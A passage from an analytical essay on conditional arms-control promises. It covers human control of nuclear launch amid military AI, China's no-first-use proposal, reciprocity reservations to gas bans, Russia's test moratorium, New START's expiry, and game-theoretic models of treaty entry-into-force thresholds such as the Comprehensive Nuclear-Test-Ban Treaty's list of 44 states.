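| 2026 | Russia | No list of actions; human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

Even the widest wording requires human control and involvement only in the critical steps, and it does not ban AI from any step. Su and colleagues find that states have yet to define which steps are critical. The American phrase "a human in the loop" is a little more exact. Under a 2012 US Department of Defense definition, a weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack a target until an operator has selected it and authorised the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve its attacks. The definition fits a missile better than an early-warning centre, where the question is how far people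 should rely on a machine's assessment.

### From the 2022 paper to the 2024 statement

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made their joint promise of human control in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the NPT. Britain had already said in June that it would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, and had urged other nuclear states to make similar commitments. The three governments attached no condition about China or Russia, so they had little to offer in return when the United States later asked those two countries for the same promise.

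In February 2023 the United States included a promise of human control over nuclear launch in a political declaration on military AI that it wanted other states to endorse. It removed the promise from the November version. Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the UN that many governments had welcomed the sentence but that the subject needed much more discussion. She said US officials had removed it so that it would not become "a stumbling block", according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. The drafters split off the nuclear promise so that states could agree on the rest. Jenkins did not say which governments had objected.

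President Biden met China's president, Xi Jinping, the same week. Press reports had predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the two sides made no such pledge and did not set up formal talks on the subject. Biden's aides said only that his national security adviser would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department called human control of nuclear launch "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior", and the United States continued to urge China and Russia to match its own statement, as Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) report in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. Chinese and US officials held a first dialogue on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May, but a US spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command would be a priority. The Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions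 on exports of AI hardware at the meeting. China had also given no substantive answer to three US proposals from the previous November, on notices of missile launches, a crisis hotline and avoiding clashes in space.

China was pressing its own proposal in the same months. It has promised no first use since its first nuclear test in October 1964, and in 1994 it gave the other four nuclear states in the NPT an unpublished draft treaty. On 12 July 2024 it submitted a working paper with a short public draft treaty to a meeting preparing the next NPT review conference. In the paper, China asked the five states to conclude a treaty on mutual no first use "or issue a political statement in this regard". William Alberque quotes the paper in a critique for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii.

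In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a Blueprint for Action, which called it "especially crucial" to keep the kind of human control that the three Western powers had promised in 2022. Those powers and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint. According to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, China and India did not endorse it.

Two months later, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saalman treats this as an advance, because earlier Chinese documents had not specified which weapons human control applied to. The sentence is much narrower than the one in the Seoul blueprint, because it leaves out the words about informing and executing decisions. A state that let software assess incoming warnings, or relay a launch order by itself, could claim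 to be keeping the Peru promise as long as a person had made the decision.

### From the white paper to the 2026 review conference

In November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control that asks states using AI for military purposes to make sure that people take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". The wording resembles that of a position paper China submitted to the UN in 2021. The 2025 wording is broader than the Peru statement because it covers conventional weapons, but vaguer because China can decide which systems are relevant. China did not withdraw what Xi had affirmed a year earlier, but its newest official text contained no specific commitment about nuclear launch.

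The NPT review conference that opened in New York in April 2026 considered both promises. On 6 May its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of a final document. Salisbury CND's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026) reports that the draft called on nuclear states to declare no first use and to take "doctrinal and force posture measures to this effect". The British campaign group credits China, the Non-Aligned Movement, legislators and activists with getting the call included. The draft also called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that several governments wanted this text to refer specifically to decisions on use.

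Viet's later drafts dropped the two passages at different times, and different states had objected to them. The United States and Russia opposed the call for no first use, while China said it was open to changes in the wording, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The call seems to have been gone by the second revision, though the only evidence is a reader's comment under Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026) that quotes the deleted sentence. The passage on human control stayed in that revision but was gone from the third, on 21 May. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) noted at the time that the third revision mentioned only discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

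Russia objected to the wording on human control. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports that it alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command systems. According to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), Russia called the reference unnecessary, although governments including those of Mexico and South Korea supported some version of it. Yet Russia's own report to the conference stated that human involvement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, so it was refusing to commit jointly to a practice it said it already followed. Russia had earlier opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

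Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. That goes further than the evidence, because the United States, Britain and France had already promised more than the deleted passage asked for. Their conclusion may be true of Russia.

Neither promise caused the conference to fail. Viet announced on 22 May that there was no consensus on the final draft. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions as a main reason.

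### Whether China made one promise depend on the other

The idea that China linked human control to no first use in 2024 is an inference, drawn mostly from timing. The United States asked for human control, and China answered by proposing a treaty on no first use, which looks like conditional accession. But none of the official Chinese texts in Saalman's survey or the Arms Control Association's list makes one promise conditional on the other. China presented its 2024 working paper as a step toward disarmament under the NPT, and its 2025 white paper contains both commitments but does not connect them. In April 2026 its chief arms-control official called again for a treaty or political statement on no first use, and Sun's *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2026) mentions neither AI nor human control. Egypt, by contrast, stated in public what it wanted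 from Israel before it would join the chemical weapons ban.

The nearest thing to a documented link concerns arms-control talks rather than human control of launch. At the 2026 conference, China objected to draft language about widening those talks to all five nuclear states. The Arms Control Association says China objected partly because the American proposal for such talks took no account of China's treaty on no first use.

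China's record also suggests that its support for human control was not strictly conditional on no first use. China proposed no first use decades before AI in launch systems became a concern, so it might well have submitted the 2024 paper even if the United States had never raised human control. And it accepted the Peru sentence although the United States had conceded nothing on first use. If China did have a condition, it either waived it or applied it only to the wider wording.

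Lawfare suggests two other reasons for China's caution. The United States had already bound itself, so a joint pledge would have required nothing new of it, and China may have seen little point in making concessions for one. China may also have valued the offer less because a rival made it, a tendency called reactive devaluation. If China distrusted the proposer, it should be more receptive to the same sentence from someone else, but the proposer should not matter if China wanted something in exchange.

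The evidence on this is thin. South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, but it is an American ally, and Saalman describes the summits as driven by the West, so China's refusal there fits both explanations. In 2026 a Vietnamese diplomat proposed the human-control language and the Non-Aligned Movement supported it, and none of the accounts of the conference names China among the objectors. That fits reactive devaluation a little better. But Xi had by then accepted the general idea, and China may have been content to let Russia object.

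Yeo and Jeong add that American controls on AI chips may have led Beijing to bargain harder for further concessions. China's complaint in Geneva shows that Beijing resented the controls, but not that it withheld a nuclear promise because of them. Xi agreed to the Peru sentence while the controls were still in place.

A wish to keep its options open explains more of what China did. China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint but accepted the Peru statement two months later, and the obvious difference was that the Peru promise covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China publishes little about its nuclear command, and Saalman finds its definition of human control unclear. It is also building up its early-warning systems. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged in its 2026 yearbook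 that China may be moving away from the strictest reading of no first use and toward an "early warning counter strike strategy". Under such a strategy, a state would launch once it detected an attack, before the enemy's warheads landed. Its leaders would have only minutes, so software that sorted the sensor data quickly would be very useful to them. That software would fall under the Seoul wording but not the Peru wording.

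This evidence is still circumstantial. American forces are adopting AI too, and the United States evidently thinks the wider promise leaves it enough room to do so. In 2024 China was also silent on hotlines and launch notices, which don't involve AI. This suggests a more general reluctance to negotiate with a state whose arsenal is much larger. Sun made this point openly, saying that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first.

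### Objections to no first use

The United States had already adopted human control, but it has treated no first use as a major concession. As vice-president, Biden said in 2017 that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons should be to deter or answer a nuclear attack. As president, he did not adopt that policy, and in May 2024 Jenkins told senators only that officials across the government would have to consider China's proposal.

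The main objection is that the United States has promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Alberque argues that if it ruled out first use, a state with stronger conventional forces might attack, believing it could win without facing a nuclear response. He expects that an American pledge would embolden North Korea against South Korea and China over Taiwan, and he thinks Russia would welcome it. Pakistan has a similar reason to refuse, since it relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger conventional forces. China's proposal is addressed to the five nuclear states in the NPT, so it leaves out Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea.

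Critics also doubt that China would keep the promise. The US Defense Department estimated in 2024 that China would have 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, up from 500, and Jenkins questioned how that growth fitted a policy of no first use. China does not disclose the size of its arsenal. Alberque notes that Russia dropped the Soviet pledge in 1993, and he believes China has repeatedly used its proposal to distract attention, first from its 1964 test, then from its tests in the 1990s, and now from its build-up. He may be right about the motive, but an offer made for selfish reasons can still be worth accepting, so this objection is weaker than the one about allies.

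In *Why a substantive and verifiable no-first-use treaty for nuclear weapons is possible* (2024), the Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin responds to doubts about credibility. He argues that a breach would be easier to detect than a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it can be hard to tell who used gas. He concedes that the main difficulty is getting early warning that a state is about to abandon its promise. To reduce that risk, he proposes that a treaty ban weapons suited to first use on a battlefield, such as nuclear landmines and neutron bombs, and verify the ban through inspections. The treaty could also ban threats of first use, which are easy to detect because a state has to make them openly. These measures would make the promise a better guide to a state's intentions, but they do not answer the objection about allies, which Li leaves to American experts and lawmakers.

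The promise that the United States prefers, to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, is if anything harder to verify than a no-first-use pledge. Everyone would know if a state used nuclear weapons first, but a state could hand part of its warning or launch system to software without any foreign government noticing. Checking would mean inspecting its command systems, which are among its most sensitive secrets, so the transparency–security trade-off would be severe. The Peru statement avoided this problem by including no verification.

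There is a practical argument for seeking promises of both human control and no first use. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister quoted by Salisbury CND, argues that a state that fears a surprise first strike is more likely to keep its forces on extreme alert, which raises the chance of an error. Pressure to react within minutes is also a reason to automate, and a believable promise of no first use would weaken that reason. But this is a poor argument for delaying human control until states promise no first use, because automation is most dangerous while they still fear a first strike.

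### Agreeing the narrow promise alone

The Peru statement shows that two rivals can agree on a narrow promise while they still disagree about the wider one. However, this promise required unusually little of either country. The United States had made a stronger one two years earlier, and China did not have to change or describe its systems. The statement was also not legally binding. In terms of the two-obligation example, the promise placed almost no burden on China, so no second obligation was needed in return.

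If China had insisted on a no-first-use pledge, it would probably have got neither that pledge nor the one on human control of nuclear launch. China may well have been keeping humans in control already, so its promise to do so was worth something to Washington, but hardly enough to change how the United States defends its allies.

Yeo and Jeong had proposed a similar route before the Peru meeting. They suggested that the two governments address each step of nuclear command separately and agree first on the easiest. The United States might accept full human control over its targeting, for example, while China accepted human involvement in the final decision. Biden and Xi agreed only on human control of the final decision.

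The narrow promise has not led to a broader one so far. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear states were holding no active talks on how to apply or enforce human control, and had not agreed on any definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. The promise has not ended the demand for no first use either. China repeated its proposal at the 2026 conference, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which has 117 members in the NPT, called on the nuclear states to adopt the policy as an interim measure until they disarm. Eighteen months is a short time to judge either effect.

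## Promises that bind only while others are bound

Biden and Xi did not specify in Peru whether either country could drop its promise if the other broke it. Governments that negotiated earlier weapons bans often addressed this with a reciprocity condition. A state that attaches one is bound only toward states that have accepted the same rule and are keeping it.

### The 1899 declaration on gas shells

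At the first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The rule applied only in wars between parties and lapsed as soon as a non-party joined such a war, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's text of *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*.

This is a general participation clause, which lifts the ban among all belligerents once a non-party joins the war. Suppose France and Germany, both parties, are at war, and a non-party enters on France's side. Germany may then use gas shells against both the newcomer and France, and France may use them against Germany. One practical argument for the clause is that allied armies often hold the same front, and a rule that protected one stretch of trench but not the next would be hard to follow. But the clause also made the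 ban fragile, because the entry of one outsider released every belligerent at once, whereas a party that wanted to leave had to wait a year after giving notice.

The United States voted against the declaration. Captain Alfred Mahan, its naval delegate, argued that nobody had yet built a working gas shell, so governments would be voting in ignorance. He added that critics had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and that it was illogical to forbid gas while allowing a torpedo to drown hundreds of sailors at night. Andrew White, the head of the delegation, disagreed but did not prevail. Mahan asked for nothing in exchange, so this was a refusal rather than conditional accession.

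Britain would accept the ban only if the vote was unanimous, and the American vote prevented that. The condition added little to Britain's safety, because the participation clause already released Britain from the ban in any war that the United States joined. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy acceded on 4 September 1900, which the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* gives as the day the declaration took effect. Japan followed a month later. Britain joined on 30 August 1907, according to the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907), which gives no reason for the timing. Britain's condition was still unmet, because the United States alone still opposed the ban at the second Hague conference, which was then in session.

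The declaration failed in the First World War, though not because of the participation clause, since the main belligerents of early 1915 were all parties. On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and Germany also accused France of having used gas first. Britain answered with gas in September. The ban had restrained no one for two years when the United States entered the war in April 1917 and the clause formally ended it.

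### The reservations to the Geneva Protocol

Governments tried again with a 1922 treaty that also covered submarines, but it never took effect. In 1925 delegates to an arms trade conference in Geneva returned to the subject, and they too worried about outsiders. Zanders (2025) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that Brazil's Admiral de Souza e Silva warned that if one powerful nation stayed out, gas-producing countries that accepted restrictions would be in a position of dangerous inequality. Delegates were thinking mainly of the Soviet Union, which was not at the conference. It joined the resulting protocol in April 1928, two months after the protocol took effect. The United States, which had pressed the conference to act on gas, stayed out until 1975.

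The Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons, but not making or storing them. Its parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", and Zanders concludes from this wording that if one party uses gas, its victim may reply with gas. He also concludes that a party has no obligations under the Protocol to an enemy that has not joined, or to one that is not a recognised state, such as a colony or an insurgent group.

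Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they joined. The Soviet Union in 1928 and Britain in 1930 declared that the protocol bound them only toward other parties, and only if enemies and their allies respected it, according to the list in ProCon's *Geneva Protocol*. The American reservation applied only to chemical weapons, so the United States gave up any right to reply with biological ones. Under Israel's reservation, which the United Nations (1971) printed in its treaty series, a violation would end the obligation "ipso facto", so Israel would not have to wait for a court or the other parties to agree that one had occurred. Roughly forty states made reservations of this general kind.

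These reservations turned a ban on use into a ban on first use. A reserving state could keep a stock of gas, train its troops with it and threaten to use it in reply without breaking the protocol. *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, describes the result as a no-first-use agreement. China wants the same kind of promise from the other nuclear states.

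The protocol failed to prevent gas attacks in two wars of the 1930s. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China had gas to retaliate with.

When war began in Europe in 1939, Britain and France announced that they would observe the protocol if Germany did, and Germany gave a matching assurance. In May 1942 Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on German cities. The United States was not a party, but Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that it would not use gas first but would retaliate. No army used gas on a large scale on Europe's battlefields, though all the main powers had stocks.

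Historians give other reasons for this restraint. Gas was poorly suited to a fast-moving war, and neither side's army was well prepared for it. Germany's fear of retaliation was also partly mistaken, because its scientists had discovered nerve agents and wrongly assumed that the Allies had them too. The threat of retaliation protected only people whose state could retaliate, and during the same years Germany murdered millions of others in gas chambers.

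### Why the condition attracts members and how it fails

Suppose a state that uses gas first gains 4 if the victim can't retaliate with gas and loses 6 if the victim does. The victim loses 10 if it can't retaliate and 6 if it does. If neither side uses gas, both get 0.

The condition makes joining safe, because a state's worst case is no worse inside the treaty than outside. A state that has promised never to use gas, and keeps its word when attacked with gas, loses 10. If its promise is conditional, it can reply in kind and loses 6, the same as if it had never joined.

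The condition also gives states a reason not to cheat, as long as the victim has the weapon. If the first user thinks the victim will reply with probability q, it expects a payoff of 4(1 − q) − 6q, or 4 − 10q, which is negative once q is above 40%. The threat is believable because the victim does better by replying than by not replying. But this only works if states keep their own gas, so a conditional ban on use tends to preserve the stocks that a fuller ban would remove.

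The damage done by a breach, real or mistaken, depends on which states it releases and toward whom. Suppose ten states join a ban, and each year each has a 2% chance of being wrongly judged by the others to have cheated. If one breach releases everyone, the ban has about an 82% chance of surviving a year and a 13% chance of surviving ten. If a breach releases the others only toward the accused state, a false alarm suspends the ban between 9 of the 45 pairs of states and leaves it in force between the rest. The effect of an outsider also depends on the clause. Under the 1899 clause, an outsider in the war released every belligerent, while under the Geneva reservations it released each party only toward the outsider itself. The clause about allies falls between the two, because cheating by one member releases a state toward the whole coalition.

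False alarms were a practical danger. In December 1943 German aircraft sank an American ship in Bari, Italy, that was secretly carrying mustard gas for possible retaliation. The gas injured hundreds of people, and the Allies hid the cause, partly because they feared Germany would conclude that they were about to use gas.

### Three states, one without the condition

Suppose states A and B joined the Geneva Protocol with the reservation and state C joined without it. Legally, C has promised A and B no more than they have promised C, because under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention A's reservation also applies to C's obligations toward A. If A attacks C with gas, C may respond with gas. The same is true between B and C, and A and B both have reservations, so the condition applies to all three pairs. An unconditional obligation would exist only between two states that both lacked the reservation,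 and on Zanders's reading of the protocol it would not exist even then.

The outcome changes if C cannot retaliate because it has destroyed its gas or never had any. Say A thinks there is a 70% chance that B would retaliate. Attacking B is then worth 4 − 7, or −3, to A, while attacking C is worth +4. The condition protects B but leaves A with a reason to attack C, which is roughly what happened to Ethiopia and China. C is safe only if others would punish A by more than A gains. C's restraint does not let A and B disarm either, because they keep their gas to deter each other.

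States eventually got out of this position by giving up the weapons together. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban possession, and their members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons, whatever others do. A government cannot consistently promise that and reserve a right to retaliate in kind, and Zanders reports that most parties have withdrawn their reservations for this reason. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gained inspections and a promise of help if attacked, which partly replaced the threat of retaliation. Israel has not ratified that convention, so its reservation still matters.

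### Russia's withdrawal from the test ban

A government can also make its restraint conditional without any treaty in force. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but never ratified it, which is one reason the treaty has not taken effect. Russia ratified it in 2000, but in November 2023 Putin signed a law withdrawing that ratification, saying this mirrored the American position. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

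The law changed Russia's legal position only a little, because a signatory still has the duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Russia's declared policy did not change. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia was still observing the voluntary moratorium on tests that the Soviet Union began in 1990 (Moscow 24's *МИД заявил, что Россия продолжает соблюдать добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания* (2026)).

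Under this kind of matching, however, each side can meet the other's standard by lowering its own. If both always do so, commitments can only shrink until one side makes the first concession.

The moratorium also depends on what each side believes about the others. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and in spring 2026 American diplomats accused China of conducting a prohibited test in 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon*, many states at the conference warned that renewed testing would severely damage the treaty. If the United States tested because it believed China had, Russia's condition for not testing would no longer be met either, all because of one disputed claim about a single event.

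### The offer to keep the New START limits

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range systems that can reach the other's homeland. It took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the caps (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026).

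New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep its central limits for one more year if Washington did the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that he proposed no verification. Trump told a reporter that the proposal "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never formally replied. When asked about the treaty later, he said "If it expires, it expires", according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

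When New START expired, Trump called it a bad deal that Russia was grossly violating and asked for a "new, improved and modernized treaty". Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, who argued that an agreement with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. He pointed to China's build-up and to Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover.

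On the eve of New START's expiry, Russia's foreign ministry declared both sides free to choose their next steps. A week later, on 11 February, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that the moratorium would stay in force, but only while the United States kept within the same limits. The Moscow Times described this as backtracking in *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits if U.S. Does* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) also mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

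The two governments have since restored some contact but have not negotiated new limits. Their armed forces agreed on the day of expiry to resume high-level talks, and in June Russia's foreign ministry confirmed that the hotlines were working and that both sides still kept some formal arrangements (Moscow 24's *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают* (2026)). At the NPT conference that spring, Russia and China urged Washington to take up the one-year offer, while the United States said it had sent both countries proposals on transparency, risk reduction and testing. Six months after expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington was refusing dialogue under current conditions and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they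 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

On 5 December Lavrov said that reviving the old agreements would hardly be useful (Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026)). He cited French plans for nuclear deterrence in Europe and the American wish to include China. He argued that Russia cannot ignore the British and French arsenals because the United States has a military alliance with those countries, while Russia has none with China. China has an estimated 600 warheads, against about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, and refuses to join talks until they have cut much further. The problem of the outsider is the same as in 1925, but here the three governments disagree about who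 the outsider is.

### Whether such pledges are worth having

Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, defends Trump's refusal of Russia's offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. He argues that Russia had violated the treaty for years, denied inspections in 2022 and then illegally suspended it, so its promise was worth nothing without inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for New START, thought the United States should accept. According to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, she told senators that another year of limits would not interfere with American preparations against China, and would spare the United States a Russian "rapid upload campaign" during that year. Uploading means putting stored warheads on missiles already deployed.

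The ease of dropping the pledge does not settle this argument, because either country could drop it. The United States could have left on the day it saw a violation, so its risk lay in the time between a secret Russian violation and its own response. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile in February and had deployed about 1,770 of them. The deployed total is above 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. With roughly 1,900 in reserve, the United States could eventually match a Russian upload, though Gottemoeller warned that Russia could move faster at first.

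Schneider's point about inspections is stronger. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, which inspectors used to check. Since inspections ended, the two sides have had to judge compliance from intelligence, which *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* (Höller, 2026) calls a fragile foundation. In its compliance report for 2024, the United States could say only that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". Russia complained that the United States had wrongly stopped counting 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers after converting them, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Each government could have claimed that the other had broken the condition. Neither abandoned the limits for this reason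 before the treaty expired, so the arrangement was sturdier than the example of ten states would suggest.

The months since February 2026 are weaker evidence. The United States never accepted Russia's offer, so any American restraint may owe more to slow preparation than to Russia's condition, and the two look the same from outside. DiNanno indicated that American forces would grow only "if directed by the President", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026) reported in October 2026 that each Ohio-class submarine still had 20 operational missile tubes out of 24 because of the conversions made under New START.

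The older cases are better evidence that conditional pledges can last. The restraint on using gas held in Europe for almost six years of total war, and the Russian moratorium on nuclear tests has lasted 36 years. In both cases a rival would probably notice a large violation at once and could answer it in kind. Small violations are harder to see, as the accusation against China shows, and warhead numbers are harder still. A conditional pledge would lack this advantage if rivals could not observe compliance, as with an AI company's promise to test its models as long as its competitors do. Putin's offer had an end date, which Lavrov's later statement did not mention. If the original terms still apply, the pledge expires on 5 February 2027.

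## Treaties that wait for enough members

Russia's offer to keep the New START limits depended on one other government, but when a ban needs many members, negotiators usually write a shared condition into the treaty, called an entry-into-force threshold. Each government that ratifies then promises restraint only if enough others ratify too. The depositary checks whether the threshold has been met by counting the instruments deposited, whereas a government relying on a reciprocity reservation has to judge its rivals' behaviour. The condition applies only once. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty already in force does not lapse merely because withdrawals take its membership below the threshold, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

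### Ten states and one ban

Suppose ten identical states are considering a ban. Restraint takes 7 from a state's payoff and adds 2 to the payoff of each of the ten, including that state. If k states restrain themselves, each of them gets 2k − 7, and each state outside the ban gets 2k.

A state that acts alone loses 5. Two states lose 3 each and three lose 1 each, so four is the smallest group that gains, at +1 each. None of the four has reason to leave. If one did, the other three would be losing and would stop as well, and the leaver would fall from 1 to 0. A fifth state gets 8 by staying outside and would get only 3 by joining, so the ban stalls at four members. The total gain across the ten states is then 52, compared with 130 under full membership.

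Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used richer models and reached a similar conclusion, that treaties no outside authority can enforce do little when many countries share the resource. In the simple example, the stable group has four members however many states there are, so it achieves 40% of the possible gain with ten states and 4% with a hundred.

Now suppose the ban takes effect only if all ten states ratify. If the other nine have ratified, a state gets 13 by joining and 0 by refusing, because any refusal ends the treaty. If some of the others have not ratified, a state loses nothing by joining, since it is not yet bound. Ratifying is therefore never the worse choice. In the earlier bargain over two obligations, state 2 had to be more than 75% sure of state 1 before it would go first, but here a state needs no confidence in the others. *Reaching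 for the Threshold* (2025) also treats thresholds as an answer to states' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate.

If a treaty takes effect only when all ten states join, one state can block it. Suppose one state would gain 20 if everyone joined but lose 25 from its own restraint. It would end up with −5, so it refuses, and all ten get nothing. With a threshold of nine, the other states can go ahead without it.

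| Ratifications required | All ten states have a cost of 7 | One state has a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | Ten join and get 13 each | Nobody is bound and everyone gets 0 |
| Nine | Nine join and get 11 each; the tenth gets 18 | The nine cheaper states join and get 11 each; the costly one gets 18 |
| Four | Four join and get 1 each; the rest get 8 | Four join and get 1 each; the rest get 8 |

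The ten states together gain more if the costly state stays out (117 rather than 112), because its restraint would cost it 25 and produce only 20 in benefits.

If ten states are all alike and a treaty needs nine members to take effect, each state would rather be the one left out. In laboratory games of this type, players cooperated well when the best result required everyone to take part, but when it required only some of them, they often deliberately blocked profitable groups, possibly because they resented the free riders.

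Governments that hope to free-ride can still gain from agreeing to a threshold. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, a working paper that a journal published in 2009, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) let countries choose the threshold before deciding whether to join. The countries adopt one even though some of them do not intend to sign. In the table, a state that expects to stay out gets 8 if four others join and 18 if nine do, so it has good reason to vote for a rule that pushes the others to join.

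### What the model leaves out

The all-ten rule depends on nine states abandoning the treaty if the tenth refuses, but those nine could sign a new treaty among themselves and get 11 each instead of nothing. A state that expects them to do this will refuse, since it would get 18 as the only outsider. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, makes this objection to theories that assume states cannot renegotiate, though they often do. He adds that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because strong temptations to stay out call for heavy penalties, which also hurt the states that impose them.

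A threshold also counts ratifications, not conduct. A member that secretly breaks the ban saves 7 and loses 2, a net gain of 5. Barrett thinks compliance is the easier problem because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider, so a penalty strong enough to keep states in the treaty will also deter cheating. That argument is persuasive for pollution that everyone can measure, but less so for weapons work that a state can hide.

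States also differ in how much their restraint is worth. Suppose the state with a cost of 25 is a great power whose restraint is worth 10 to every state, itself included. If all ten join, the great power gets 18 + 10 − 25, or +3, and the others get 21 each. With a threshold of nine, the great power stays out and gets 18, and the others get 11 each. Requiring all ten is better here, provided the other nine would really refuse to go ahead without the great power. Negotiators who want particular states to join can name them in the threshold or weight the count, as the Montreal Protocol did by requiring ratifiers to represent two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting substances.

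Finally, everyone in the model decides at about the same time, but real ratifications can take decades. In that time, a state on the list may change government, build the weapon, or withdraw its ratification, and the states that ratified early have no treaty in force.

### Why the test ban names 44 states

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and under Article XIV it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it.

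The list came out of a dispute over which states had to join before the treaty could take effect. According to the official analysis reproduced in FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, several nuclear states, among others, insisted on including all five nuclear powers in the NPT and the three "threshold states", India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT and had, or could soon have, nuclear weapons. Other negotiators would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or covered only those eight.

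The drafters therefore looked for a neutral rule that would produce the eight names. A state is on the list if it was a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, formally participated in the conference's 1996 session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's published tables of countries with power or research reactors. The date mattered because the conference had admitted Israel and other states the day before. The participation requirement kept out Yugoslavia, whose legal status was in dispute.

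This rule covered 36 states besides the intended eight, including Egypt, Iran and North Korea, and gave each of them a veto. Article XV of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* bars reservations to its articles, so a state on the list can't attach conditions to the main text when it ratifies.

### India's condition and Pakistan's

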